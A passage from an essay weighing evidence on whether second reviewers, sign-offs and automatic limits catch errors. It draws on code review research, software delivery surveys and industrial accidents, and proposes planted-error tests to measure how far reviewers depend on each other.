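The most relevant evidence that a second person can help comes from software engineering. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality* (McIntosh et al., 2014) examined three large open-source projects. Parts of the software where few changes had been reviewed were associated with up to two additional defects after release. Parts where changes had been reviewed, but with little participation from reviewers, were associated with up to five. Difficult code may be more likely both to get hurried reviews and to contain defects, so this doesn't prove that better reviews would have prevented them. But it suggests that a reviewer's involvement matters at least as much as whether a review takes place.

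Approval by someone far from the work has a poorer record. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) reports surveys of people who build and run software. Teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board released changes more slowly, and their changes failed just as often. The book recommends review by colleagues on the team, combined with automatic tests. These findings are correlations in what people reported about their own employers, and organisations with fragile systems may be more likely to set up such boards.

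The evidence from plants is mostly accidents in which a permit or review was missing or went wrong. Flixborough is a strong argument for having a competent engineer examine a design, but it can't show how many bad designs such reviews stop. A before-and-after study of permits would be hard to interpret, because companies that introduce a permit system often retrain staff and replace equipment at the same time. The near misses at the energy trading firm remain the clearest industrial evidence that colleagues catch errors.

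### What this does to the three views

A second trained person is most useful when they check the thing itself, such as the valve, the server or the client's original instruction. A reviewer is therefore worth having only if they have a separate source of information and the skill to use it. A compliance officer who can't read code might contribute more by choosing difficult tests for the algorithm than by reading the developer's summary.

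A machine could have made the decisive comparison in several of these cases, which supports the argument for automatic limits. It could have checked Knight's eight servers or held Citibank's payment, and a physical lock would have served the same purpose at Piper Alpha. However, a bug disabled Citigroup's duplicate-order control, which shows that someone also needs to test automatic limits after each change.

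The hospital study and Knight's certificate are the best evidence so far for doubting sign-off, since in both cases nearly all the signatures were in place and did little or nothing to reduce errors. There is less reason to doubt reviews in which people take an active part. The software projects and the optional checks by nurses both suggest that such reviews help, though neither proves it.

Firms already keep records that could settle much of the question of whether a second signature catches errors. Payment systems log the entries that a checker sends back, and software tools log the changes that reviewers request. Plants keep permit audits, reports of valves that verifiers found in the wrong position, and change requests that engineers refused. Companies seldom publish these records, partly because doing so would reveal their errors.

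A firm could use planted errors to measure the dependence between reviewers as well as how often each one misses an error. It could give 100 faulty requests to reviewers who see only the original documents, and 100 similar ones to reviewers who also see a colleague's conclusion and signature. If the first group missed 10 and the second missed 40, the degree of dependence would be (0.4 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1), or one third. Nuclear engineers have relied on assumed values for this number since the 1980s.
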